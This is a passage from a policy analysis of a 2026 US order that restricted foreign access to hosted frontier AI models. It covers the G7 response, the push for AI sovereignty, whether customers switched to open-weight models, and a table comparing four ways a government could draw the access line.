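The order came on a Friday evening, and the G7 summit began in Évian-les-Bains, France, the following Monday. On his way there, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told reporters that the affair showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), an Associated Press report. In a speech in Dublin, he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Politicians and other prominent people in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the order a wake-up call, and some described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure. Tom's Hardware adds that many of them complained that any government might be able to do this, rather than singling out the United States.

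Allied officials first tried to negotiate to regain access. At Monday's dinner, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report, says the idea was to give access to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. A White House official responded that the administration was in open communication with its allies and remained committed to addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

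On Wednesday the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, and that Canada agreed. The leaders made no binding commitments, but issued a joint statement promising closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said Europe and the United States had to be strong partners and shared an interest in citizens and companies being able to use the best models safely. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports the joint statement and her remarks, and notes that the G7 has no formal powers.

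The talks produced no quick result for allies. Lutnick's second letter, nine days after the summit, restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organizations, so a Canadian power company still could not use it to look for flaws.

The order also strengthened the case for *AI sovereignty*, the idea that a country should have AI that no foreign government can switch off, by giving people who already held this view their best example. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes the order as confirming a European fear and further boosting the European Union's sovereignty plans. The push for sovereignty also had earlier causes. Canada announced a scheme to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies a few days after Trump's June 2 executive order, before Lutnick's letter. France had already started requiring civil servants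 to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French product. Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE described a "general anxiety" about depending on other countries for strategic infrastructure and a desire to do something about it, "whatever that is".

### Whether customers switched

There is little evidence so far that customers changed suppliers because of the order. Demand for Chinese open-weight models was strong that summer. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. But by then Fable had been back for more than two weeks, and Kimi K3 was attractive for other reasons. Webster lists the general advantages of such models as lower prices and the freedom to adapt them and run them on one's own computers.

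In AISI's network tests, a full run cost about $85 with either of the two Claude Opus models and about $46 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. A company that moved to GLM in July might have done so to save money, because of Lutnick, or for both reasons.

The order made one advantage of open-weight models easier to appreciate. AISI notes that users can depend on them because the provider can't change or discontinue them. A hospital in Lyon that has downloaded a model can keep using it through any diplomatic dispute. Finding out how many organizations adopted open-weight models for this reason would require comparing customers who lost Fable in June with similar customers who never used it. A provider of several models, such as a cloud company, probably has the data. Large customers change suppliers slowly, so much of the effect might not show up until their contracts come up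 for renewal.

### Four ways to draw the line

A government that still wants to restrict a hosted model could bar every foreign person, as in June 2026, or only people in listed countries. It could also bar companies based on where their headquarters or owners are, or bar everyone except users it has vetted.

| Who loses access | Effect on a rival intelligence service | Main losses |
|---|---|---|
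| Every foreign person | Stops agents who can't pass as American. Misses Americans who work for them or pass on answers | Allied defenders, foreign staff and customers abroad. Americans have to prove their status |
| People in listed countries | Stops open use from those countries. Misses agents who work elsewhere or hide their location | Ordinary users, researchers and dissidents in those countries |
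| Companies with listed headquarters or owners | Stops subsidiaries with known owners. Misses individuals and hidden owners | Subsidiaries with no ties to a hostile state, and their staff |
| Everyone except vetted users | Stops anyone without a place at an approved organization. Misses insiders there | Most of the public, small companies and volunteer maintainers, including Americans |

All four rules have the same maximum security benefit, because the advantage ends when a rival can download an equal model. They differ only in how close they come to that maximum and in what is lost in the meantime.

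Rules based on a user's country or a company's headquarters do allies almost no harm, but they mostly stop people who tell the truth about themselves. Intelligence services are unlikely to do so, and Anthropic's experience with thousands of fraudulent accounts suggests that even companies can get around such rules. The rules still have some value for a model on general sale, because they keep a hostile state's firms from buying openly and in bulk and force spies to make some effort to get access.

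Barring every foreign person adds only modest security over a ban on listed countries and owners. It also stops agents who use a genuine Canadian or French identity, but a competent intelligence service can respond by recruiting an American or stealing an American's identity, which is harder but something such services have done before. In exchange, the government shuts out users from all allied countries and makes its own citizens prove their citizenship. It is hard to think of a model for which this would be the best of the four choices, unless officials had only hours to act and meant the order to last for days.

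Vetting comes closest to the ceiling because an agent can't simply open an account. It is also the only one of the four that can keep a rival out while letting in a German electricity company or Britain's testers by name. But it excludes nearly everyone else, so it suits a narrow, dangerous ability much better than a model that people mostly use to write letters and fix spreadsheets. Anthropic tried to separate dangerous abilities from everyday uses by offering Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted users, but this separation is only as good as Fable's safeguards.

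Any of these rules should also end once rivals can download a comparable model. In July 2026 there was a case for making a small company that maintains a widely used program wait for Mythos 5, because attackers had nothing as good that they could run on their own machines. Since November 4 they have had Kimi K3.1 Pro, so keeping the company waiting would now deny it a tool that attackers can roughly match for free.
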